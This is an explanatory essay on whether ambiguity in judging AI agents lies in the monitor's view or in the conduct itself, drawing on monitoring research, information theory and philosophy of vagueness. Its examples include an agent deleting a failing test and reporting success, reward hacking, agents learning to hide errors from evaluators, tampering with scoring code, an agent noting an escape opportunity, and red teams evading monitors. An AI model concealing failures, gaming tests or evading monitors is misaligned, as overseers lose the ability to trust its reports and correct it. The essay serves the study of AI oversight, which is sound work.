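# Is behavioral ambiguity a property of the action or of the observer's view?

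## What an overseer sees of an agent, and what makes conduct ambiguous

An AI system's behavior is ambiguous when a reviewer could reasonably reach more than one verdict on it. This has become a practical problem because companies now let AI systems work on their own for long stretches, and someone then has to judge whether what the system did was acceptable. Sometimes the reviewer cannot tell, perhaps because they saw too little, but the doubt may also remain however much they see.

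The OECD describes an AI agent as a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them partly on its own initiative, using tools when a goal requires them. Most current agents consist of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and a surrounding program that lets the model act. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls that program an agent harness. The harness passes inputs to the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. A tool might be a web browser, a command line or a database connection. The model chooses each call based on the results of earlier ones, so a mistake early in a task can affect every later step.

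An agent's trajectory is the ordered record of its messages, tool calls and their results. Anthropic distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent that books flights may finish with the words "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A reviewer who reads only the closing message is trusting the agent's claim about the outcome.

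Many models also write out their reasoning before they act or answer. Tekofsky (2025), in *What's your AI thinking?*, likens this text, called the chain of thought, to a scratch pad on which the model writes notes to itself. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why it can be revealing. Developers typically train reasoning models by rewarding the final answer without directly grading the reasoning, so the reasoning may contain things that training discourages in the answer, including an intent to misbehave. Models that exploit a flaw in their training setup often write that they are doing so, in phrases like "Let's hack". *Chain of Thought Monitorability* also warns that the chain of thought is an incomplete record, since some of the computation behind an action may not be written down. Anthropic's definition of a trajectory includes the reasoning,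 but measuring what the reasoning adds requires a narrower definition that separates the chain of thought from the messages and tool calls.

A monitor is a person or AI model that reads some of this material and judges it. Agents produce so much work that the monitor is usually an AI model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that AI companies, outside organizations and governments already use such monitors during training, evaluation and deployment. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with probes that read a model's internal activations, then uses a model-based reviewer and AI investigators, and ends with a human response. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says that a monitor commonly reviews an agent's actions,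 its chain of thought, or both. It also finds that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening.

### Three views of the same run

A monitor's view is what it gets to see of an agent. An output-only view contains only the final answer, report or end state. A trajectory view adds every message, tool call and result. The widest view that researchers usually compare also includes the chain of thought. The widest view isn't always the default. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) limited its monitors to actions in its main experiments because a chain of thought may be unavailable or may not accurately reflect what drove the agent.

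*Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes on checking programs as they run, gives an exact version of this idea. It defines a run as a sequence of events, where each event is the set of facts that hold at that step. An observer can perceive only some kinds of fact, and the observer's view of the run is what remains after deleting the others from each step. For example, if the run is {p}, {p, e}, {r} and the observer cannot perceive e, the observer receives {p}, {p}, {r}, which is also what the observer would have received if e had never happened. Two runs are indistinguishable to an observer when they produce the same sequence of observations. The observer would need a different view to tell them apart, however carefully they read the observations.

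Few monitors ever have the full record, which goes beyond all of these views. It is everything anyone could know about the run: the instructions, the trajectory, the chain of thought, the system logs and the rules that applied.

### The deleted test

Suppose a company tells an agent to get a software project's tests passing before a release. Each test is a small program that checks whether the software does one thing correctly, and one test is failing. Later, the agent reports "all tests pass".

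The agent's report is true, but the trajectory shows that the agent deleted the failing test and then ran the remaining tests, which all passed. Before the deletion, it wrote in its chain of thought that the test looked obsolete. The company's instructions don't cover whether the agent may delete obsolete tests.

The case is invented, but programmers encounter similar ones. Kent Beck, a programmer and longtime advocate of writing tests first, told Heavybit that he scolds a coding agent that has commented out a batch of tests by saying, "We don't do that here." One of the standing rules he gives his agents in *Persistent Prompting* (Beck, 2025) begins "Never delete tests". *FrogNano* (2026), which reports on the training of a small coding agent, describes auditing software that looks for similar conduct, including patches that delete or relax a check inside a test, markers that skip an existing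 test, and final messages claiming that tests pass when the visible trajectory contains no passing run.

In the invented case, a reviewer who sees only the output has very little evidence. Rerunning the tests would not help, because the agent deleted the one that would have failed. A reviewer with the trajectory can see the deletion but not the reason for it. The chain of thought gives a reason, though possibly not the real one. Even then, the reviewer does not know whether the test was in fact obsolete, which the project's history might show, or what the company would have wanted, which the person who gave the instruction might be able to explain.

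### What the agent did, whether it was permitted, and why

Asking whether an agent misbehaved combines three questions: what the agent did, whether it was permitted to do it, and why it did it. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) makes a similar separation when it lists mistakes, unauthorized actions and unsanctioned strategies as things monitoring should catch. Separating these questions matters because any one of the answers can be in doubt while the others are clear.

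Even someone who has an agent's whole trajectory can be unsure what the agent did. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) builds test tasks around this possibility. In these tasks, an agent requests a change and gets an ambiguous reply. The request, the requirements and the history up to that reply are the same in both versions of a task, but the change took effect in only one of them. An agent that tries again will duplicate the change in that version, and an agent that stops will leave the change missing in the other. A reviewer reading the record up to the reply can see that the agent had permission to make the change and what its purpose was. But the reviewer, like the agent, can't tell whether the change happened until somebody checks the state of the system.

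In the deleted-test case, a reviewer who has the trajectory and believes the chain of thought still doesn't know whether the agent had permission. Permission can be unclear even when a rule exists. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of how coding agents earn credit through shortcuts, includes a run in which the agent acknowledged a constraint on modifying tests and then created a new test file in the project's test folder. The record shows both the act and the agent's stated plan to run the new file, but whether a ban on modifying tests extends to adding one depends on the rule's purpose. In a more benign case reported by Anthropic, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while working on a simulated flight booking. The model failed the test as written but, in Anthropic's judgment, served the customer better than the expected answer would have.

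An agent's reasons can be unclear even when the act and the rule are both clear. In the experiments of *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), the researchers told a coding agent not to modify a test file, an instruction that the invented company failed to give. Some of the test files demanded two different outputs for the same input, so no honest program could pass. An agent that edits such a file has broken the rule, and nobody needs its chain of thought to establish that. But it may have been correcting what it took for a typo, or trying to pass by any means. The AI judge in those experiments had to decide whether the *purpose* of an edit was to pass the tests by illegitimate means, and it saw one edit at a time. Its instructions listed kinds of code, any one of which was enough for a finding of guilt, so in effect the judge inferred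 the purpose from the form of the edit.

That choice is defensible, and other auditors have made a similar one. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, has its auditor search an agent's transcript for signs of intent, such as a remark about just making the test pass, but counts them only as supporting evidence. The agent's reasons hardly matter for some purposes, since the company needs its test back either way, but they matter a good deal for predicting what the agent will do next. An agent that misjudged one old test calls for a different response from an agent that removes whatever prevents it from reporting good results.

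### When a verdict is ambiguous

A verdict is an answer to a stated question about conduct, and a standard is the rule or definition a reviewer uses to reach it. Conduct is ambiguous for a given question when a competent reviewer who has read everything in the view and applied the standard correctly could reasonably reach more than one verdict. Ambiguity therefore depends heavily on the question. For a reviewer who has the trajectory, "did the agent delete a test?" has one reasonable answer. But "did the agent conceal a failure?" has at least two, because the agent left the deletion out of its report, and the omission could be concealment or brevity.

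A monitor's mistake does not make conduct more ambiguous. If the deletion command sits in the middle of a very long trajectory and the monitor misses it, that is reader error. It can look like ambiguity, because a second monitor that catches the command will reach a different verdict. The same monitor can also give different results on the same trajectory, because AI models usually choose their words with some randomness. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* ran some of its monitors three times on the same material to measure this variation. It mainly reflects the monitor, so a raw count of disagreements will tend to overstate how much of the conduct was ambiguous.

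Ambiguous conduct also differs from an ambiguous instruction, which can be read in more than one way, although the two often occur together. Anthropic found an example of an ambiguous instruction while auditing Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. A task might ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked one particular location, so an agent could fail through no fault of its own. Anthropic advises writing tasks on which two experts, working independently, would reach the same verdict.

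An unclear instruction need not produce unclear conduct. If the agent in the deleted-test case had stopped to ask whether it could remove the test, nobody would have wondered whether it misbehaved, even though the instruction was vague. Conversely, if the company had banned deletions outright, a reviewer who read only "all tests pass" would still not know whether the agent had obeyed.

View-dependent ambiguity is doubt that would disappear if the reviewer had the full record. Residual ambiguity is doubt or disagreement that remains among competent reviewers who have the full record. How much of each occurs in real agent work is largely an empirical question.

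### Where the doubt might lie

One position is that ambiguity belongs to the observer's view, because the agent either misbehaved or did not, and a reviewer with the full record would know which. Another is that it belongs to the action or the agent's situation, because unclear instructions and circumstances can leave no definite answer to whether the agent misbehaved, whoever is looking. A third possible position is that ambiguity depends on the conduct, the observer's view of it and the standard for judging it, so changing any of them can create or remove the doubt.

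The choice between these positions affects where an organization directs its effort. If overseers see too little, the remedy is more logging and wider access for monitors. If the agent's situation is unclear, the remedy is clearer instructions, and if reviewers lack a shared definition of wrongdoing, someone has to write a better one. An organization can do several of these at once. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people, beyond the remit of their task. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the response: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a reassessment of how the institute designs tests and their environments. Live monitoring changes what overseers see and when, while redesigning a test changes the agent's situation.

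A company with a smaller budget can easily choose the wrong remedy. Storing every keystroke of every future run would not give the company in the deleted-test case a policy on obsolete tests. The company could adopt Beck's rule, but it might never learn whether its agents followed it if reviewers still read only final reports.

The order of the remedies may matter too. *Endogenous Interpretation* (2026), a theoretical paper on inferring a computation's structure from traces of its activity, distinguishes ambiguity caused by gaps in the traces, which more traces can reduce, from ambiguity caused by the analyst's choice of what counts as behavior. The analyst has to make that choice before the set of possible interpretations is defined. The deleted test seems similar. Until the company decides whether leaving a deletion out of a report counts as concealment, nobody can work out how much additional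 logging would help its reviewers detect concealment.

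## The case that ambiguity lies in the observer's view

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined two boys, each rapidly contracting his right eyelid. One has an involuntary twitch, and the other is winking at a friend. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz (1973), in *Thick Description*, pointed out that a camera would record the same movement in both cases, although the difference between a twitch and a wink is vast. Ryle added a third boy, who parodies the wink to amuse his friends and may first rehearse the parody in front of a mirror. On film, the parody and the rehearsal would also look the same as the wink. Someone with only the film could not tell which of these they were watching, but there would still be a fact about which it was.

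Ryle called "rapidly contracting his right eyelids" a thin description. A thick description adds what the movement was for and which shared code gave it a meaning. Vincent Descombes (2002), in *A confusion of tongues*, stresses that on Ryle's account the boy's contracting his eyelids and his winking are one act, which the thick description just describes more fully. Descombes also explains Ryle's observation that verbs such as "obey" don't name a separate act that someone could perform on its own. A soldier ordered to lower his arms obeys by lowering them.

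"Conceal" seems to be a verb of the same kind. In the deleted-test case, the log records a deletion and a report that omits it, but no separate act of concealment. If ambiguity lies in the observer's view, the agent was still either hiding a failure or not, and the reviewer's doubt reflects what the reviewer has missed.

Placing ambiguity in the observer's view explains how two careful reviewers can disagree about the same run, since one may have read the report and the other the trajectory. It also explains why doubt so often disappears when somebody opens the log, and it makes ambiguity possible to calculate.

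### Uncertainty in 100 runs

Suppose an agent ended 100 runs with the report "all tests pass" but concealed a failure in 20 of them. A reviewer who reads only the reports cannot tell the runs apart, so for that reviewer each run has a 20% chance of concealment.

Information theory measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no verdict by its entropy. If the probability of "yes" is p, the entropy in bits is

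H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 0 bits when the answer is certain and 1 bit when the two answers are equally likely. When one answer has a 20% probability, entropy is 0.72 bits. A reviewer in this position makes the fewest mistakes by clearing every run, and is wrong about 20 of every 100.

A reviewer with the trajectories can see that in 25 of the runs the agent deleted a failing test and did not report it. Of those 25 runs, 18 were concealments. The other 75 runs include 2 concealments, perhaps because the agent noticed a fault that no test covered and kept quiet about it. Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains once the reviewer knows which group a run belongs to, with each group weighted by its share of the runs:

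0.25 × H(18/25) + 0.75 × H(2/75) = 0.25 × 0.86 + 0.75 × 0.18 = 0.35 bits.

This reviewer makes the fewest errors by calling all 25 deletions concealments and clearing the rest. That gives 7 false accusations and 2 missed concealments, an error rate of 9%.

The chain of thought divides the 25 runs further. In 15 of them, the agent wrote that it meant to hide the failure, and all 15 were concealments. In the other 10, it called the test obsolete, and 3 of those were concealments. A reviewer with all of this information has 0.22 bits of uncertainty left and can reduce the error rate to 5%.

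| View | Concealments in each group the reviewer can distinguish | Conditional entropy | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final report only | 20 of 100 | 0.72 bits | 20% |
| Trajectory | 18 of 25; 2 of 75 | 0.35 bits | 9% |
| Trajectory and chain of thought | 15 of 15; 3 of 10; 2 of 75 | 0.22 bits | 5% |

Other numbers would give the same pattern, because each view in the table is a function of the one below it. Anyone who has the trajectory can work out what the reader of the report saw. When a finer view splits a group of runs, the group's concealment rate is the weighted average of the rates in the smaller groups. Here, 20% is a quarter of 72% plus three quarters of 2.7%. The entropy curve is concave, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never rises above the curve. The entropy of the average rate is therefore at least as large as the average of the entropies. In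 symbols, if V is the verdict, X is the finer view and f(X) is the coarser one, then

H(V | X) ≤ H(V | f(X)).

The same argument works for errors, because at a concealment rate of p, the lowest possible error rate is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is also a concave function.

Under the inequality, a finer view may not help much. Suppose an extra log let the reviewer divide the original 100 runs into 50 with 5 concealments and 50 with 15. Conditional entropy would fall from 0.72 to 0.68 bits, but concealment would still be less likely than not in both groups, so the reviewer would still clear every run and make 20 mistakes.

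The inequality also holds only on average. The 25 runs with an unreported deletion have an entropy of 0.86 bits, and the 10 runs in which the agent called the test obsolete have 0.88 bits, both more than the 0.72 bits for the whole set. Learning of an unreported deletion raises the chance of concealment from 20% to 72%, so the reviewer's best guess changes from no concealment to concealment, and it is now wrong 28% of the time instead of 20%. A reviewer who opens the log of one suspicious run could truthfully say that it made the case less clear. This is compatible with the view position, because the other 75 runs became much clearer, but a story about a single confusing log is weak evidence about whether logs help.

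### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

A company may care about things other than entropy and error rates. Missing a concealment might harm it far more than a false accusation, for instance. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell studied a comparison that covers every possible decision. He defined an experiment as anything that produces an observation whose probabilities depend on the true state of the world. Following earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, he called one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person using it can attain any expected losses attainable with the other.

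Blackwell showed that this holds whenever someone could produce the less informative result from the more informative one by discarding detail or adding noise, without making new observations. Statisticians now call this garbling. A final report is a garbling of the trajectory that contains it. An AI-written summary of the trajectory is also a garbling, even if the model words the summary differently each time.

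Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, briefly explain why garbling never helps. Someone with the finer view can always garble it themselves and then decide as they would have with the coarser view, so they can do at least as well, whatever the decision and whatever the prior odds.

The converse, that a view at least as good as another for every decision must contain the other in this sense, is harder to prove. Blackwell's 1951 paper proved it for questions with two possible answers, and his *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) proved it without that restriction. He also showed that for two-answer questions, the views can be compared in terms of two kinds of error. If the question is whether the agent concealed a failure, these are false accusations and missed concealments. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on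 Comparing Experiments* adds that a more informative view is one that lowers expected uncertainty at least as much as the other on every concave measure, including entropy and lowest error.

A finer view is never worse, but it may not improve a given decision. Suppose that investigating a run costs the company one unit and always uncovers any concealment, while missing a concealment costs ten units. With only the reports, the company should investigate all 100 runs, at a cost of 100 units. With the trajectories, it should investigate only the 25 deletions and accept 2 missed concealments, at a cost of 45. Adding the chain of thought cuts wrong verdicts from 9 to 5 but doesn't change this decision, because the 10 runs in which the agent called the test obsolete would still cost 10 units to investigate and 30 to ignore.

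Many pairs of views can't be ranked in this way. One monitor might read an agent's tool calls without its chain of thought, while another reads the chain of thought without the tool calls. In general, neither could reconstruct what the other saw. The proof in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) implies that each of two such views is strictly better than the other for some decision.

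Measuring the amount of information doesn't resolve this either. In an example from Rauh and colleagues, a decision-maker faces three possible states of the world, in one of which no action earns anything. One signal leaves an average of 0.91 bits of uncertainty about the state, and another leaves 1.25 bits. The decision-maker still earns more on average with the second signal (1/2, against 3/8), because the first mainly identifies the state in which there is nothing to gain. A log could have the same flaw if it were very detailed about matters that have no bearing on the verdict. The view position therefore gives strong support for adding to what a monitor sees, but much weaker support for replacing one kind of evidence with another.

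### Evaluators who see only part of the behavior

Seeing only part of a behavior also affects how developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of a model's behavior, and the developer trains the model toward the examples those people prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the people comparing examples see only part of the behavior and have to guess the rest.

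In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs two pieces of software, and a human evaluator reads the log. The agent can add a command that discards error messages before they reach the log. If the log contains no message about the second installation, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If the evaluator considers hiding unlikely enough, RLHF will teach the agent to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent's behavior looks better to the evaluator and the evaluator overestimates it by more.

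They also describe an opposite failure, overjustification, in which the agent gives up some real performance to show the evaluator what it did. Suppose the same behavior always produces the same observations, and standard RLHF selects a policy that is not truly optimal. They prove that this policy, compared with a truly optimal one that RLHF would not select, must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

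Standard RLHF causes part of the trouble by treating evaluators as if they saw everything. Lang and colleagues therefore ask what a learning system could infer if it knew exactly how the evaluators form their beliefs, and they base their definition of ambiguity on the answer. The definition concerns the return function, G, which scores each complete sequence of states by adding up the rewards for the individual states, possibly with less weight on later ones. An evaluator who sees a sequence of observations averages the scores of the state sequences that might have produced it, weighted by how likely each one seems. If B is the matrix of those beliefs, the averages are B·G. The evaluator's preferences depend only on the differences between these averages.

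If the true scores were G + G′ instead of G, where B·G′ = 0, the changes would cancel out in every average and the evaluator would give exactly the same feedback. The learner could not tell which scores were right, even with unlimited feedback. The ambiguity is the set of all such G′ that could arise from rewards for individual states, written ker B ∩ im Γ, where Γ is the matrix that turns rewards into returns. If the set contains only zero, the feedback determines G up to an added constant, which does not affect which behavior is best.

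In the installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. A learner can therefore infer only the average value of those two outcomes from the feedback. It could assign a huge reward to success with suppression, offset by a low reward for success without it, and still match all the feedback. It might then train an agent to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator.

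If evaluators saw every state, this ambiguity would disappear. This strongly supports the view position, because it proves that one kind of ambiguity exists only because the evaluator's sight is limited. But limited sight doesn't always create ambiguity. In another of the paper's examples, the log shows nothing both when an installation succeeds and when the agent skips it, yet the ambiguity is zero because the evaluator's feedback and known beliefs still determine the return function. Lang and colleagues also ran a small test with a simulated evaluator in four settings. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four, while a version that accounted for the evaluator's limited sight found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that ambiguity would remain in that setting.

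The ambiguity in this work is about what the evaluator wants, as a learner would infer it from feedback, whereas the reviewer in the deleted-test case is unsure what the agent was doing. The theorem shows that doubt caused by a limited view can remain even with unlimited data and a perfect model of the person judging. This is a reason to take seriously the idea that some doubts come from the observer's view, but the theorem does not show that better logs would settle whether an agent misbehaved.

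### How far an agent can go before its goal shows

Research on goal recognition is closer to the reviewer's problem because it involves inferring an agent's goal from its actions. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) asked how to arrange an environment so that agents reveal their goals early. They measured this by worst-case distinctiveness, the length of the longest path an agent can take before an observer can tell its goal. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (2019), by the same researchers, extends the measure to observers with missing or unreliable sensors. A path is non-distinctive if the observations it produces could also have come from a path to a different goal.

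Their running example is an airport hall with one entrance, a domestic gate on one side and an international gate on the other. A passenger taking a shortest route can walk four steps straight ahead before having to turn, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. If some of the floor has no sensors, a passenger bound for the international gate can take one more step, to the side, without anyone noticing, which raises the measure to 5. A barrier just inside the entrance makes passengers turn immediately. This lowers the measure to 0 with full sensor coverage and to 1 with sensors missing. In the second case, adding one sensor lowers it to 0.

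In the original hall, poor sensors account for only one of the five steps. The other four would remain ambiguous even with a camera over every tile, because passengers for both gates walk them the same way. Keren and colleagues draw this distinction. A goal stays hidden from an observer who sees every action only if the behavior fits more than one goal, but it can stay hidden from an observer who sees less even if the behavior fits only one.

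Defenders of the view position can reasonably reply to this objection that "full observability" in the airport model covers only movements. An observer who could also read boarding passes would know each passenger's goal before the first step. An AI agent's instructions and chain of thought might also reveal its goal, if they are accurate. This reply assumes that the agent has a definite goal.

The airport results also depend on how direct the passengers' routes are assumed to be. If passengers may take up to two steps more than necessary, the worst-case distinctiveness of the original hall is 6. The single barrier no longer lowers it, and the designers need three barriers to do so. AI agents often take roundabout routes, so this version is probably more relevant to them.

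Keren and colleagues also assume that the recognition process does not affect how agents behave. The mathematics of views needs a similar assumption because it compares two views of the same conduct. If agents acted differently once their overseers began reading trajectories, the company would no longer be comparing two views of the same 100 runs. Deceptive inflation shows one way this could happen, since the evaluator's limited view shapes the agent's conduct through training.

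### Whether every run has a true verdict

The calculation on 100 runs started with a count of 20 concealments, which depends on how someone defines concealment. Suppose the company adopts a stricter definition, under which every unreported deletion of a failing test counts, and the total rises to 27. A reviewer with only the reports now has 0.84 bits of uncertainty, and one with the trajectories has 0.13 bits and an error rate of 2%. The chain of thought adds nothing, because the agent's reason for the deletion no longer matters. The uncertainty has changed a great deal, although the reviewers have the same evidence as before.

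A defender of the view position can say that the two definitions correspond to two different questions, each of which has a true answer for every run. That seems right, and it leaves the mathematics intact, but it narrows the position. Conditional entropy cannot rise as the view becomes finer, but the inequality doesn't guarantee that it reaches zero when the reviewer has the full record. It reaches zero only if the standard is precise enough to settle every run. Lang and colleagues openly make an assumption of this kind by positing a single evaluator with a fixed reward function. They suggest that this may suit cases in which a written policy or constitution guides the evaluators' choices, but the company in the deleted-test case had no written policy on obsolete tests.

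Geertz held that an anthropologist's data are already interpretations of other people's interpretations, so he didn't think an observer could collect the plain facts first and interpret them afterward. His main illustration is a story he heard in Morocco about events in 1912. Robbers from a rebellious tribe attacked a merchant named Cohen, who then went with a local sheikh and an armed party to claim compensation under a traditional trade pact. The tribe agreed to hand over 500 sheep. The French had officially abolished such pacts, but a French captain had told Cohen unofficially that he could go at his own risk. When Cohen returned with the sheep, the French accused him of spying, imprisoned him and took the animals.

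Some of the disagreement was about facts, since the French didn't believe Cohen's account of how he got the sheep. A complete film of the expedition might have cleared him of spying, but it would not have settled whether an abolished pact and a captain's unofficial remark entitled him to the sheep.

Descombes objects that Geertz goes too far in the other direction. A description must be able to be false, and if an ethnographer's notes contain only interpretation, there is nothing in them to get wrong. This objection is persuasive about what happened, because either the tribe agreed to hand over the sheep or it didn't. It has less force about whether Cohen was within his rights. The case for locating ambiguity in the observer's view likewise seems strongest about what an agent did. It is plausible about why the agent did it, so long as there is a fact about the agent's purpose. On whether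 the agent had permission, it depends on somebody having already made a rule that covers the case.

### Whether the reader uses the view well

The error rates in the 100-run example are the lowest attainable, since they are those of an ideal reviewer who notices everything in the view and knows how often each pattern goes with concealment. A more trusting reviewer might have the trajectories but assume that agents usually have a good reason for deleting a test. This reviewer would clear all 100 runs, missing 18 concealments among the 25 runs with unreported deletions and 2 elsewhere. The error rate would be 20%, the same as without the trajectories. The view contained the evidence needed to do better, so the extra mistakes are reader error.

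Experiments on goal recognition show that inferring an agent's goal depends on both how much of its behavior is observed and how the observer uses those observations. *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared several methods on the same trajectories, randomly removing steps so that each method received between 10% and 100% of them. Every method did worse as more steps were removed, as the view position would predict. But one planning-based method declined much more than the others, with its scores falling by about half when only 10% of the steps remained. The missing steps alone can't explain this difference, which comes from how each method used the remaining steps.

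A real monitor's error rate therefore includes both errors from missing evidence and errors from misreading the evidence it has. Only an ideal reader is guaranteed to do at least as well with a finer view, and some real monitors gain nothing from extra logs. One practical check is to give a stronger monitor the same material from runs whose true verdicts are known. If it reliably gets the verdicts right, the view already contained enough evidence, and the weaker monitor's mistakes are not a reason to add more logging.

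## The case that ambiguity lies in the action or the agent's situation

Checking a monitor against known verdicts assumes that every run has a verdict, but people who locate ambiguity in the action or the agent's situation think some runs have none. In the deleted-test case, the company could read everything the agent wrote, interview the person who gave the instruction, and still find no answer to whether the agent was allowed to delete the test, because nobody had decided.

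The three arguments for this position concern the agent's instructions, the concepts that reviewers apply (such as "deceptive"), and the fact that different goals can produce the same behavior. They are easy to confuse with one another, but some are much stronger than others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes relative from absolute borderline cases. A case is relative if one way of investigating leaves it open but another could settle it. For example, people may be unable to tell by looking whether a boy is obese, but his mother can calculate his body mass index. A case is absolute if no possible method of inquiry would settle it. Relative cases correspond roughly to view-dependent ambiguity and absolute ones to residual ambiguity, so each argument here needs an absolute case.

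### Instructions that leave the question open

The company told its agent to get the tests passing and said nothing about obsolete tests. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described this kind of gap in a 1902 dictionary entry, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He called a statement vague when it is uncertain whether the speaker, had they considered some possible case, would have taken the statement to exclude it. The uncertainty has to come from the speaker's own unsettled habits of language, not from an interpreter's ignorance of those habits.

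On this account, an instruction's silence alone doesn't make the agent's situation ambiguous. Suppose the manager who wrote the instruction had refused every earlier request to remove a test. She would have refused this one too, and a reviewer could learn that from her colleagues, so the doubt would be view-dependent even though the instruction was silent. But suppose she had never considered the matter and had no settled practice. If the reviewer asks her afterward, she may say that of course the agent should have left the test alone. She would then be making a new rule, even if she sincerely believed she had held it all along.

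In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, the philosopher Kit Fine (1975) invents a predicate, "nice", with two rules. A number is nice if it is greater than 15, and it is not nice if it is less than 13. Neither rule covers 14. Someone who knew everything about the number 14 still couldn't work out whether it was nice, because the predicate has no rule for that case.

Fine also invents a predicate with conflicting rules. One rule says a number is nice only if it is greater than 15, and the other says any number greater than 14 is nice, so they conflict at 15. He classifies this as ambiguity, where a word has too much meaning, and the gap at 14 as vagueness, where it has too little. Instructions to agents can fail in both ways. A company might tell an agent to make every test pass and never to alter a test, when one of the tests is wrong, as in the coding tasks that no honest program could pass. Conflicting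 instructions are also one possible explanation for why a model resists being shut down mid-task.

One objection is that a general rule could fill the gap. A company might hold that its agents may do anything it hasn't forbidden, or that they may do only what it has authorized. Either default would settle whether the agent was allowed to delete the test, and a rule about which instruction takes priority would settle many conflicts. The objection is partly right, because the full record includes general policies and established custom, so real gaps are probably rarer than a literal reading of the instructions suggests. But the company must have had the default before the run. If it didn't, it can adopt one now, and Fine's account allows for this, since he thinks people can close a gap by extending a word's meaning without changing it. Adopting a default after the run is a decision about how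 to treat the agent, though, and no investigation of the run could have uncovered it.

The argument is limited to permission. The company still knows that the agent deleted a failing test and left the deletion out of its report. It might also reasonably fault the agent for not asking when in doubt, even if there is no answer to whether the deletion was permitted.

### Borderline cases of "knowingly misaligned"

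Some developers have begun building misalignment classifiers, AI models that read an agent's trajectory and judge whether the agent knowingly acted against its developer's specification. Researchers who built one argue that these classifiers are hard to test because an "intentionally misaligned trajectory" is not a precise concept.

Misalignment classifiers can be compared with control monitors, which help prevent a specified bad outcome, such as an agent copying a model's weights to an outside server. To test a control monitor, a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) looks for attacks that cause the outcome without triggering the monitor. Anyone can check in the simulation whether the outcome occurred, so a successful attack is a clear failure of the monitor. A red team attacking a misalignment classifier has no such check. It needs trajectories that are misaligned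 but don't look misaligned, and removing the signs that would trigger the classifier also removes the grounds for calling the trajectory misaligned.

In the main example, an agent is writing code that uses a database function. It notes in its scratchpad that the function doesn't filter out malicious commands, adds that this is a great opportunity to escape, and then uses the function without any protection. This is clearly misaligned, but if the red team removes the incriminating note, the same tool calls could be an honest mistake.

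The researchers concede that many cases are clear. For example, agents have tampered with the code that scores their work and could later acknowledge that this violated the specification. The researchers also ran their classifier on about 3,000 transcripts and reviewed the 25 it rated most suspicious, judging 6 to be misaligned, 5 false alarms and 14 ambiguous. These were roughly the most suspicious 1%, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary work is ambiguous. The 14 cases seem to have been ambiguous for different reasons. Some involved code with both harmful and harmless uses, where the doubt is probably about what the specification forbids. In others a model had made up an answer, and the doubt is more likely to be about whether the model knew the answer was made up.

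The database example supports this position less than it first appears to. Taking out the note changes the evidence. If an agent meant to create a weakness and kept that out of its scratchpad, there is a definite answer to whether it was misaligned, but the reviewer doesn't have it. This is what we would expect if ambiguity were a property of the observer's view.

A better example would be one in which the reviewer has all the relevant facts. Suppose a reviewer could measure exactly how confident the agent was that the company would object to the deletion. An agent that was 99% confident knowingly went against the company's wishes, and one that was 1% confident did not. The case of an agent that was 60% confident is unclear because "knowingly" has no agreed cut-off, and further measurement won't help because the reviewer already has the number.

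### Whether borderline cases have hidden answers

Philosophers disagree about whether there is a true answer in such cases. In *Vagueness*, Timothy Williamson (1994) argues that vagueness is a kind of ignorance. He holds that removing one particular grain of sand turns a heap into something that is not a heap, although we cannot know which grain. On this view, there is also an exact level of confidence at which an agent starts to act "knowingly".

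Standard logic gives some support to this claim. If a one-day-old is a child and a 100-year-old is not, there must be a last day of childhood. Williamson argues that nobody can identify that day because knowledge requires a margin for error. Suppose someone correctly judges on that day that a person is still a child. They could easily have made the same judgment a day later and been wrong, so they were right by luck and didn't know. Crispin Wright, in *Intuitionism and the Sorites Paradox* (2021), replies that this argument shows at most that we couldn't locate a sharp cut-off if there were one, and gives no reason to think there is one.

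Fine's 1975 paper defends a rival theory called supervaluationism. Roughly, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words completely precise, and false if it is false on all of them. If some acceptable definitions of "knowingly" include the agent that was 60% confident and others exclude it, then "the agent knowingly broke the rule" is neither true nor false. Dorr's *Vagueness Without Ignorance* (2003) gives an everyday example of the intuition that ignorance isn't the source of vagueness. A person who knew every relevant fact about a two-thirds-full glass would still be reluctant to say whether it is "pretty full".

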